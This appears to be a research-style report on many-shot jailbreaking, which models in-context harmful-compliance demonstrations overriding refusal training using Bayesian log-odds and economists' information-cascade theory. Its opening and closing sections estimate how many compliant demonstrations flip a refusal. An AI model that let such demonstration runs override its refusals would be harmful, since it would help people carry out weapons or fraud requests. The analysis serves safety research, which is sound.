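# When a Few In-Context Examples Override Trained Safety Behaviour

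## Trained dispositions, examples in the prompt, and the question

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. This training can fail when the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) already contains a series of examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests. The model may then follow the pattern and answer the next harmful request too, even though the model itself is unchanged.

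### How a text predictor comes to refuse

Developers build these models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in books, web pages, computer code and forum threads by adjusting its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the result, called a base model, to an author with a large cast of characters, because predicting a novel or an online quarrel takes some model of the people in it. The helpful assistant is one of these characters, and prompting alone can bring it out. The paper mentions an early prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, which made a helpful reply to the next request the likely continuation.

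Post-training, the second phase, makes that character the default, so the prompt doesn't need sample conversations. It usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers write or collect requests with good replies and train the model to predict those replies. For harmful requests, the good reply is a refusal. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. A widely used form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as a baseline. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The last two stages can overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the engineers' overview *Large Language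 Models* (2026) explains, fits a second model to people's rankings of answers and then uses that model's scores as the reward, so it belongs to both.

Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the version from each training stage, gives a sense of how much data post-training uses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO. Most of this data is unrelated to safety. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs.

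The effect on refusals is still large. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct after each training stage and had another model judge the replies. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of such requests, the judge marked 39.0% of the base model's replies unsafe, then 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 5.3% after DPO and 3.9% after RL. On a second set, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4%, 4.8%, 8.9% and 9.8%. Nearly all of the drop came with SFT. The difference between the SFT and final figures on SORRY-Bench is within run-to-run variation (two runs of the same SFT model scored 3.0% and 3.9%), but the rise on AILuminate looks too large to be explained that way.

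Post-training gives a model a tendency, or trained disposition, whose strength is a matter of probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed this by repeatedly putting 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five post-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced its single most probable answer. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the model's probabilities, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A model that refuses on every ordinary try may still have a small chance of complying, which examples in the prompt could increase.

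### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates it with translation. If a prompt lists "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "house: maison", and ends on "cheese:", the model will very likely supply "fromage", though no instruction mentions French. Each pair is called a demonstration, or shot, and a prompt with three of them is a three-shot prompt.

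*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) builds on a common account of this ability, in which the model infers a hidden task from the examples. After three English-French pairs, "translate into French" fits the text much better than "translate into Spanish" or "give a synonym", and the model predicts the next word accordingly. Users rely on this ability all the time to show a model what they want without spelling it out.

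If each demonstration pairs a harmful request with a reply that helps, the prompt fits an assistant that answers such requests much better than one that refuses them. The inference that produced "fromage" now favours a helpful answer to the next harmful request, while post-training favours a refusal. Ackerman and Panickssery write that with enough demonstrations, in-context learning overrides the safety training. They also point out that chat models mark text with a role, such as user or assistant, and that in post-training the assistant's text usually keeps within the developers' limits. A conversation in which the assistant has already broken those limits many times is therefore unlike most of what post-training covered, which may be part of the reason the model stops refusing.

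### Odds, log-odds and the weight of an example

Comparing the effects of training and of the examples requires a common unit, here log-odds. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If a model would comply with some harmful request once for every 1,000 refusals, its odds of compliance are 1 to 1,000 and its log-odds are about -6.9. Log-odds of zero mean that compliance and refusal are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that compliance is more likely.

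Evidence multiplies odds. The likelihood ratio of an example is the probability of seeing it if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. Say that a certain demonstration is twice as probable in a text whose assistant complies as in a text whose assistant refuses. Its likelihood ratio is 2, and by Bayes' rule it turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into 2 to 1,000. Multiplying by 2 is the same as adding 0.69 to the logarithm, so on this scale evidence simply adds up:

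log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + the sum of the examples' log likelihood ratios

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applies this equation to language models. It assumes that the probability of a behaviour tracks the probability the model gives to the matching hypothesis. The prior log-odds then measure how strongly the model is disposed against the behaviour before it sees any examples, and the log likelihood ratio is the weight of each example. With a prior of -6.9 and a weight of 0.69, the sum is:

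| Demonstrations | Odds of compliance | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | -6.9 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | -3.4 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 256 to 1,000 | -1.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 3.5 | 97% |

The log-odds rise at a constant rate, but the probability barely changes over the first five examples and later rises from 20% to 80% over four. The crossover point, the number of examples at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the trained one, is ten here (6.9 divided by 0.69). A disposition a thousand times stronger, with odds of 1 to 1,000,000, would need twenty examples, only twice as many. Halving the weight per example would also double the number. If models behaved like this, making them refuse bare requests more reliably would add rather little protection against long runs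 of examples, and a training method that cut the weight per example would help much more.

Part of post-training's effect fits the first term of the equation quite directly. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) writes out the DPO objective, which depends on how much the log-odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one have risen since the DPO stage began. When the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer, DPO lowers the log-odds of compliance, at least for requests like those in its data. Arora and colleagues also applied a Bayesian model to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, and the fitted prior on unsafe behaviour was lower afterwards.

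However, the prior probably varies between requests, even for the same model. Angell and colleagues found some requests that produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples, which puts the log-odds near -9 or below, and a few that produced one on the first sample. Each request would then have its own crossover point, so an average over many requests should rise more gradually than the values in the table.

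The table also assumes that every example carries the same weight, so the tenth counts as much as the first. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models pick up the structure of a graph from their prompts, fits a curve in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If evidence grew with the square root of that number, a case that needs ten demonstrations in the table would need about a hundred.

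### Two ways to measure the effect

The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) ran each of 1,404 harmful requests with two random draws of demonstrations and used a classifier to identify the refusals among the 2,808 replies. This rate is easy to understand and close to what people worry about.

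The measured compliance rate also depends a good deal on the judge. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, one judge classified 3.4% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to SORRY-Bench as unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge classified 17.0% as fulfilling the request. The ranking of models changed too, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a far smaller model, doing worse than GPT-5.5 under the first judge (5.7%) and better under the second (13.1%). Compliance rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a change within one study, under one judge, is much more reliable evidence.

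The other usual measure is the probability that the model gives, after a particular prompt, to a compliant reply the experimenter has chosen in advance. The negative logarithm of that probability, called the negative log-likelihood or NLL, falls as the reply becomes more probable. It is 6.9 for a probability of one in 1,000 and 2.3 for one in ten. For longer replies, researchers commonly average the NLL over the tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Ackerman and Panickssery used both measures. They recorded the NLL of 100 fixed replies as the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 48 in steps of two, and had two other models judge the model's own replies to the longest prompts.

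The NLL changes before any reply does. In the table, five demonstrations raise the chance of compliance about thirtyfold, to 3.1%. A model that always gives its most probable answer would still refuse, so its compliance rate on that request would stay at zero. If compliance meant a single fixed reply, the NLL of that reply would have fallen from 6.9 to 3.5. Sampling many random answers can also reveal a change, but only if the behaviour is common enough to appear in the sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instance of it, so counting cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

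A compliance rate can jump suddenly even when the underlying probability of complying changes gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a pass mark turns a steadily rising score into a jump from failure to success. Some jumps are real, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites sharp transitions during training that also appear in continuous measures. A sudden rise in compliance is therefore weak evidence of a tipping point until someone has checked the log-probabilities.

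The NLL also has a weakness, because it is computed for one particular wording. Dai and Patel found that some models copy the format of the demonstrations even while they refuse, so a fixed reply may become more probable partly because the model has picked up its style. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem in most of their tests by asking yes-or-no questions and reading the probability of each answer directly. However, saying yes to a statement about one's character is quite different from helping with a fraud.

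### The question in two parts

In this arithmetic, the number of demonstrations needed to override a trained refusal depends on the prior log-odds and the weight per example. The arithmetic does not show what determines either quantity, whether the weight stays constant as examples are added, or what happens when the examples conflict or their order changes.

The other part of the question is whether economists' models of information cascades and herding predict that number, or anything about it that simply adding up the evidence does not. In these models, people choose one after another, each with some private information and knowledge of the earlier choices. In a cascade, the earlier choices outweigh a person's own information. A language model with a run of demonstrations in its prompt is in an outwardly similar position, where its trained disposition corresponds to the private information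 and the demonstrated replies to the earlier choices.

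## How information cascades and herds form

Economists developed the theory of information cascades to explain why people so often make the same choice, and why that choice is sometimes a mistake. Two 1992 papers presented the idea independently, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In both, each person wants to choose correctly and can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Conforming brings no reward in itself, so people copy an earlier choice only because it may reflect information they lack.

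In Banerjee's example, people choose between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B, and generally believe that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private signal, such as a friend's tip, that favours one restaurant and may be wrong. Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer from her choice that her tip favoured A. His own tip favours B, so the two cancel, and he follows the slight general preference for A.

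He would have gone to A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing about his tip from his choice. She is in the position he was in, and so is everyone after her. All hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed his own tip, the third would have known about it, and she and everyone after her would have gone to B. Ignoring his tip was sensible for him but harmed the people after him, which Banerjee calls a herd externality.

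### The simple model, person by person

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch start from even odds instead of 51%. In their model, people adopt or reject a behaviour, but the arithmetic is the same for restaurants. Suppose each tip is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A tip for A has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which is 0.85 in log-odds. Anyone exactly undecided tosses a coin.

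The first person follows her tip, so her choice reveals it. If she goes to A, the public belief (what an onlooker would conclude from the visible choices alone) moves from even odds to 2.33 to 1 in favour of A.

If the second person's tip also favours A, he goes to A. If it favours B, it cancels hers and he tosses the coin. So he chooses A 85% of the time if A is better (70% plus half of 30%) and 65% of the time if B is better (30% plus half of 70%). His choice of A is therefore much weaker evidence than hers. Its likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, which raises the public odds to 3.05 to 1.

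A tip for A would bring the third person's odds to 7.1 to 1, and a tip for B would bring them down to 1.31 to 1, which still favours A. She goes to A whatever her tip, and this is an information cascade. Onlookers know she would do so with either tip, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the public odds stay at 3.05 to 1. Everyone after her faces the same odds and also goes to A whatever their tip.

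| Choice of A by the | Chance if A is better | Chance if B is better | Likelihood ratio | Public odds on A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first person | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 2.33 to 1 |
| second person | 85% | 65% | 1.31 | 3.05 to 1 |
| third person | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.05 to 1 |
| thousandth person | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.05 to 1 |

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third starts again from even odds. Only the lead of one restaurant over the other matters, and a cascade begins when that lead reaches two. That usually happens fast. The first two people split only 21% of the time, and the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 0.04%.

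A cascade can easily settle on the worse restaurant. When A is better, the first two people both choose A with probability 0.595 and both choose B with probability 0.195, and otherwise the process restarts. The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.75. For a general signal accuracy p, the formula is

chance of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 - p + p²))

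People who ignored each other would be right 70% of the time, so watching the crowd adds only five percentage points. They would do far better if they could see all the earlier tips, not just the choices, because the majority of a hundred such tips is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field's first thirty years, show that seeing only choices gives people at most half of the possible improvement, however accurate the tips are. With 70% tips, it gives them about 18%.

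The 3 to 1 figure assumes that undecided people toss a coin. If they follow their own tip instead, as some versions of the model assume, the second person's choice fully reveals his tip. Two matching choices then give odds of 5.4 to 1, and the eventual cascade is right about 84% of the time. Under either rule, evidence stops accumulating once one option leads by two choices.

### Order, small shocks and well-informed people

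Only the first few tips count, so the order in which they arrive can determine where everyone goes. If the first four people have tips for A, A, B and B, in that order, everyone goes to A, but if the same tips arrive in the order B, B, A, A, everyone goes to B. Economists call this path dependence. Because of it, identical populations can settle on different choices, much as separate groups of listeners in the Music Lab experiment made different songs popular.

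Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a thousand people have gone to A when a newspaper prints a tip for B that, like each person's private tip, has a 70% chance of being right. The public odds on A fall from 3.05:1 to 1.31:1, so the next person with a private tip for B will choose B. Someone with a tip for A would still choose A, so people's choices again depend on their own information, and later people can learn from those choices. In this example, any public signal for B that is more than 57% accurate would break the cascade. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that public information weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade of any length.

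The mere possibility of a change can end the run. If there is a little over a one-in-five chance that the better restaurant has been picked again at random since the run began, the public belief in A drops below 70% and people go back to following their own tips, whether or not a new pick was made.

In a cascade, later followers add no information, so a run of a thousand breaks as easily as a run of three. When people conform out of fear of punishment or a wish to fit in, however, the pressure grows with the crowd, so a long-standing custom should be harder to shift than a new one. One way to tell the two apart is to introduce a little contrary evidence after runs of different lengths.

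One advantage of fragile cascades is that wrong ones need not last. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how often a thousand people, each with a tip that is 75% accurate, end in the correct cascade. Without any public information, they do so 81% of the time. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. They also offer a possible case from a village in New Mexico, where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947 but had fallen to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. I think this example fits only loosely, since people who had eaten the corn had plenty of evidence of their own.

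The order of arrival also matters when some people know more than others. Suppose everyone knows that the first person's tips are right 71% of the time, against 70% for the rest. If she chooses A, the odds that A is right are 2.45 to 1, and a contrary tip only lowers them to 1.05 to 1. The second person therefore follows her whatever his own tip, and so does everyone after him. The crowd is then right 71% of the time, which is worse than the 75% it would reach if her tips were no better than theirs.

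An expert who chooses later can break a cascade. Someone whose tips are right 80% of the time will trust a tip for B even during a cascade on A. If others know how accurate her tips are, her choice of B brings the public odds close enough to even that they go back to following their own tips. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

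### Stronger signals and finer choices

In the example all tips are equally strong, so no single tip can outweigh a lead of two. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied private signals of varying strength. They call signals bounded if their strength has a limit, and unbounded if arbitrarily strong ones can occur, however rarely. The restaurant tips are bounded, since none shifts the log-odds by more than 0.85, so no tip can overturn a public belief of 1.12 (the logarithm of 3.05).

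With unbounded signals, a wrong herd can't last forever, because someone eventually receives a signal strong enough to go against it. Those who choose later know that only strong information could have caused that choice, so they take it seriously, and over time the public belief converges on the truth. An earlier version of the paper, Smith and Sørensen (1996), also distinguishes herds from cascades. With unbounded signals, nobody is ever in a cascade, because some possible signal would always change their choice, yet from some point on everyone chooses alike. With bounded signals that vary continuously, each choice may reveal a little less than the one before, and the public belief can settle short of certainty without a cascade ever starting.

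*A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (Ban and Koren, 2020) works out examples for short runs of choices. The accuracy of people's signals is spread evenly between 50% and some maximum, and each person knows the accuracy of only her own signal. If the maximum is 55%, the public odds have stalled at about 1.2 to 1 after eight matching choices. If it is 100%, which makes the signals unbounded, the odds are 17 to 1 and still rising. In the second case, n matching choices give odds of 2n + 1 to 1, so each later choice still adds to the odds, but ten matching choices bring them to only 21 to 1.

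In the same set-up, an unbroken run of matching choices is mild evidence that the choices are right, because a wrong run is more likely to be broken. After eight matching choices, the ninth person has about an 11% chance of holding a tip strong enough to justify choosing differently if the eight are wrong, and about a 0.3% chance if they are right.

It is unclear how much the distinction matters in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that no data could distinguish a world where extremely strong signals are very rare from one where they don't exist. Learning can also be so slow that a wrong herd lasts as long as anyone cares about, and if private information costs even a little to acquire, people eventually stop acquiring it. Smith and Sørensen also let people differ in their preferences. Beliefs can then settle at a point where no one can draw a clear lesson from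 past choices, and choices stay split indefinitely.

Cascades also depend on choices being too coarse to reveal everything that people know. Suppose each person announced the probability that A is better instead of picking a restaurant. The first person with a tip for A would announce 70%. The second would announce 84% with a tip for A and 50% with a tip for B, so anyone could work out his tip from the change. No information would be lost, and after ten tips for A the announced odds would be about 4,800 to 1. Banerjee makes the same point with an example in which people guess the average of some quantity and the guesses converge on the right answer.

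Adding a few options can make things worse, though. In one case from the survey, the truth is either 0 or 1, people guess it by picking a number from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance between the guess and the truth. With 70% tips and only 0 and 1 to choose from, the first person follows her tip and expects a penalty of 0.3. If 0.5 is also available, she picks that whatever her tip, because the penalty is certain to be 0.25. Others can't learn her tip from her choice, so everyone after her picks 0.5 as well. With five options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when tips are only 51% accurate, having 49 options is no better than having three.

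Whether herds form also depends on the payoffs. In Banerjee's full model, people can choose any point on a line, but only one exact point has a payoff. Herds form despite this continuous range of choices, because nobody gains by moving her choice slightly towards her own information. If half of the people have a signal and 70% of signals are right, his formula gives a chance of about 18% that nobody ever picks the right point, however large the population. If people chose without seeing each other's choices, someone in a large population would almost certainly pick it.

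### Counting copies as evidence

All of this assumes that people work out how much copying lies behind each choice they see. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) drops that assumption and models naive people, who treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own signal. Eyster and Rabin interpret this as inattention. People who see a crowd at restaurant A don't consider whether the diners followed one another, which is different from believing that they didn't.

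When a hundred people in a row have chosen A, a rational observer can infer at most two of their signals, while a naive observer counts all hundred choices as signals. In the example with 70% tips, each choice multiplies the naive observer's odds by 2.33, so ten matching choices give odds of about 4,800 to 1 (2.33^10). This calculation adds a constant weight to the log-odds for each choice, as the earlier table did for each demonstration. The next table compares the naive figures with the rational ones, including those from Ban and Koren's unbounded case, where the average tip is slightly better, at 75%.

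| Matching choices | Rational, equal tips | Rational, unbounded tips | Naive, equal tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.05 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 3.05 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 8 | 3.05 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 880 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.05 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |

In the simple model, naive and rational people would go to the same restaurants, since both start to ignore their own tips once one restaurant leads by two. But naive people become surer as the herd grows, so it takes more evidence to change their minds. After ten choices of A, a single newspaper tip for B ends the rational cascade. The same tip lowers the naive odds on A from 4,800 to 1 to about 2,050 to 1, so naive people still choose A. It would take ten such tips to bring their odds back to even.

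Naive counting can also mislead people in settings where rational people always converge on the truth. In Eyster and Rabin's main case, signals are unbounded and choices fully reveal beliefs. The second person's announced belief includes the first person's signal, so a naive third person who adds up both announcements counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. If the first signals are misleading, later ones may never outweigh them. In simulations, naive people ended up certain of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. By comparison, in any setting with two equally likely answers, the chance that a rational person is 99% sure and wrong is at most about 1%. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found and repaired a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty.

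The problem also arises in other settings. In *Sequential Naive Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021) show that when people choose between two options and see only how many chose each, naive inference does not reliably lead to the truth, whatever the signal structure. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) found that when people observe only some of their predecessors, wrong herds become more likely as each person observes more predecessors, because more of what they see stems from the same few early choices.

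However, more copying can make a herd better evidence. In Antić and Pei's *Informative Imitation* (2026), some people know for certain whether a risky option is worthwhile, and everyone sees only the last few choices. If those choices all match, they may be the end of a much longer run. Runs last longer when uninformed people copy more, and a long run is likely to include more people who knew the answer.

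### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) were the first to document information cascades in an experiment. Later experiments have shown that people follow the crowd less readily than the theory implies. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-study found participants following their private signal more often than was optimal, given how informative earlier choices actually were. A 2013 reanalysis with more data and a modified method found a weaker version of this tendency, and a 2022 study found it only when the private signal conflicted with others' choices.

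That is compatible with naive herding, even though naive herders give the crowd's choices too much weight. A person may give other people's choices too little weight overall and still fail to notice that most of those choices repeat the first few. Eyster and Rabin argue that failing to notice the repetition matters more in the long run, because it determines whether later information can correct an early mistake.

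Dasaratha and He (2019) tested directly for the second error in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*. They put 1,040 people into sequences of 40, in which each person guessed a hidden state from a private signal and the guesses of some predecessors. The probability of seeing each predecessor's guess was 25% in half of the sequences and 75% in the other half. Someone using only the private signal would be right 69% of the time. The last eight people in each sequence beat that by 8.7 percentage points when they saw few predecessors' guesses and by only 4.1 points when they saw many. Rational people in their place would have been right at least 96% of the time when they saw many guesses, so seeing fewer could barely have improved their accuracy.

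Two further results make redundancy the likely cause. People late in the sequence went against their own signals about equally often in both conditions (138 and 136 times), so the difference didn't come from stubbornness. In a variant where the first 32 people guessed independently, without seeing anyone else's guesses, the last eight did better with the denser view (72.5% against 68.2%). Even so, 72.5% is low for people who saw some two dozen independent guesses, which suggests that they also gave the crowd too little weight.

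Correcting for redundancy can require people to move against what the earliest people said, which they hardly ever do. Suppose four people at a time announce their beliefs, having seen all earlier rounds. Each second-round announcement includes all four first-round signals, so adding up the second round counts those signals four times. To recover the true total, an observer has to subtract the first-round announcements three times. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite a proof by Eyster and Rabin that rationality calls for limited imitation, and often for such anti-imitation, in virtually all settings. When Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker ran a four-at-a-time experiment in 2018, participants rarely anti-imitated, and they would have done much better on average by ignoring everyone else.

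Agranov and colleagues (2026) found a case where imitation helps. Their 606 participants guessed over twenty rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, and each draw had a 60% chance of matching the majority colour. Some groups of eight saw all the draws that anyone in the group had made, while others saw the same draws and each other's past guesses. Participants who also saw the guesses did better, even though the guesses contained no extra information about the urn and treating them as evidence should have made people less accurate. Participants relied on others mainly when the draws were nearly balanced and the right answer was hard to work out, so the guesses probably helped them check their own reasoning.

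Participants who saw only their own draws and the others' guesses still did better than people who saw only their own draws. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although they had twice as many draws between them.

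## What herding models predict for a prompt

A prompt can be compared with a cascade by treating each demonstration as an earlier person's choice, the trained disposition as the private signal, and the model's reply as the next person's choice. A run of demonstrations in which an assistant helps with harmful requests resembles a line of diners who all went to restaurant A, and a model trained to refuse resembles the next diner, who arrives with a strong tip for B. The economists' papers don't discuss prompts, so this mapping and the predictions based on it are this report's own.

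Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, apply cascade theory to a sequence of separate programs, each of which combines a language model with a component that applies Bayes' rule. Each program reads its own text, such as a product review, sees what earlier programs decided and makes its own decision. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that such a sequence ends in a cascade, even if the programs share a limited number of their private observations. A prompt, by contrast, involves only one model, and the earlier decisions are text that someone put there.

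### Matching the parts

| Cascade model | Restaurant example | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | Which restaurant is better | Whether the assistant in this text helps or refuses |
| Earlier choice | An earlier diner's restaurant | The reply in a demonstration |
| Public belief | What the visible choices alone imply | What the demonstrations alone imply |
| Private signal | A friend's tip | The trained disposition |
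| Next choice | The next diner's restaurant | The model's reply |

A disposition with odds of 1,000 to 1 against compliance is far stronger than a 70% tip, which gives odds of 2.33 to 1, so the language model is in the position of the expert who arrives late.

The prediction also depends on whether the disposition is private, meaning that only the reader has it. Suppose instead that the assistants in the demonstrations had the same training, so each started at 1,000 to 1 against complying and complied anyway. An ideal reader, meaning someone who draws the correct inference from the text, would conclude that the first assistant had a very strong reason to comply. In Ban and Koren's unbounded case, where each matching choice adds 2 to the odds, that single compliance would move the reader from 1 to 1,000 to about 2 to 1 in favour. If the disposition is private, the same case requires 500 examples.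 The calculations below treat it as private because the demonstrations usually come from whoever wrote the prompt, not from a model with the same training.

### Where the match is poor

A language model receives all the examples at once, while a diner sees a crowd form person by person, but this difference matters less than it seems. The tenth person in a cascade model also has nine earlier choices in front of her, and the theory concerns only what she infers from them. Arieli and colleagues drop the order altogether and let each person see only the totals. An ideal reader still needs to judge how the choices came about, because copied choices deserve less weight than independent ones. A prompt written as one long conversation suggests copying, since each reply comes after all the earlier ones.

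A more serious problem is that the demonstrations may not reflect anyone's information. Diners have to eat what they choose, but anyone can write a prompt in which an assistant complies. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) studies a similar problem in a market where some customers are fakes who always buy, to make a product look good. Genuine customers know the proportion of fakes but can't tell which purchases are fake. They therefore discount every purchase but give full weight to a decision not to buy, because only a genuine customer would make it.

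If each customer's private signal is right 70% of the time and half of the customers are fake, the likelihood ratio of a purchase falls from 2.33 to 1.31. One decision not to buy then outweighs three purchases, and a buying cascade takes four purchases in a row to start, instead of two. Adding fake customers can also make a cascade on a bad product less likely. When their share passes 31%, the chance of one drops abruptly from about 37% to 21%, because starting a cascade then takes three purchases in a row.

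An equally suspicious reader of a prompt would give less weight to compliant examples and relatively more to refusals. If she simply added up the discounted weights, she would need 26 examples to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1. Her doubts therefore raise the number of examples needed, but they remove the examples' effect completely only if she is certain that every one is fake.

The examples may also have a single author. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) shows that rational people who never move against a predecessor can imitate at most one of several predecessors who share a source of information. By the same logic, a hundred replies from one author should count for about as much as one.

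When every piece of evidence agrees, the agreement can itself suggest a common source. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the potter used an additive that makes the test indicate Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot came from. Confidence in a British origin peaks at odds of about 21 to 1, after five results that all indicate Britain. With more such results, the odds fall to 9 to 1 after ten and then continue towards even, as the additive becomes the better explanation.

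A reader with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against compliance, and the same 1% suspicion that the demonstrations share a common source, would never come to favour compliance. If she thought the chance of a common source was only 1 in 100,000, she would start to favour compliance at the ninth example and return to refusal at the nineteenth.

However, the single-author objection depends on what the reader wants to learn. A hundred replies by one author express only one opinion about whether an assistant should help, but they are also a hundred observations of how that author's assistants behave. Gunn and colleagues note that a long enough run of heads shows that a coin is biased. The next reply in the text presumably has the same author, so for a model that predicts text, a single author could be a reason to expect more compliance. The single-author case below describes a reader who wants to know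 what an assistant should do.

Finally, the disposition may be a value rather than a belief. A hundred meat-eaters going to a steakhouse gives a vegetarian no reason to go. In an extreme example from Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey, half of the people want the opposite of what the other half want and nobody knows who is who, so choices carry no information. If refusal is a value, the number of demonstrations shouldn't matter.

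The best reply relies on the view of Marks and colleagues that the assistant is one of many characters the model can produce. The refusing character may have firm values, but the demonstrations are evidence about which character is speaking in the text. They could therefore change the model's output without changing any character's values. This is plausible for a base model but less certain after post-training, which may have made refusal partly independent of what the text suggests. If so, the log-odds of compliance should rise less than the demonstrations would justify, or not at all.

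### Three ways to count a run

Suppose the odds of compliance are 1 to 1,000 before any demonstration, and each demonstration reflects a signal with 70% accuracy. A single demonstration then has a weight of 0.85. A naive reader counts the full weight of every demonstration. A rational reader in the simple cascade model stops at a public belief of 3.05 to 1, and a reader who attributes all the demonstrations to one author stops at 2.33 to 1. The table shows the resulting probability of compliance.

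| Demonstrations | Naive counting | Rational cascade | One author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 2 | 0.54% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
| 8 | 47% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
| 9 | 67% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.30% | 0.23% |

The naive reader needs 6.9/0.85, or about 8.2, examples, so she crosses over at the ninth. With naive counting, a long enough run of examples overrides any finite disposition, but in the other two cases no run can override a disposition stronger than the cap.

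The cap depends on how informative each example is. If signals were 97% accurate and undecided people followed their own signal, two matching choices would give odds of about 1,045 to 1, just enough to overcome this disposition. More generally, the simple cascade model predicts that if two examples don't change the reply, two hundred won't either.

### When rational readers cross over

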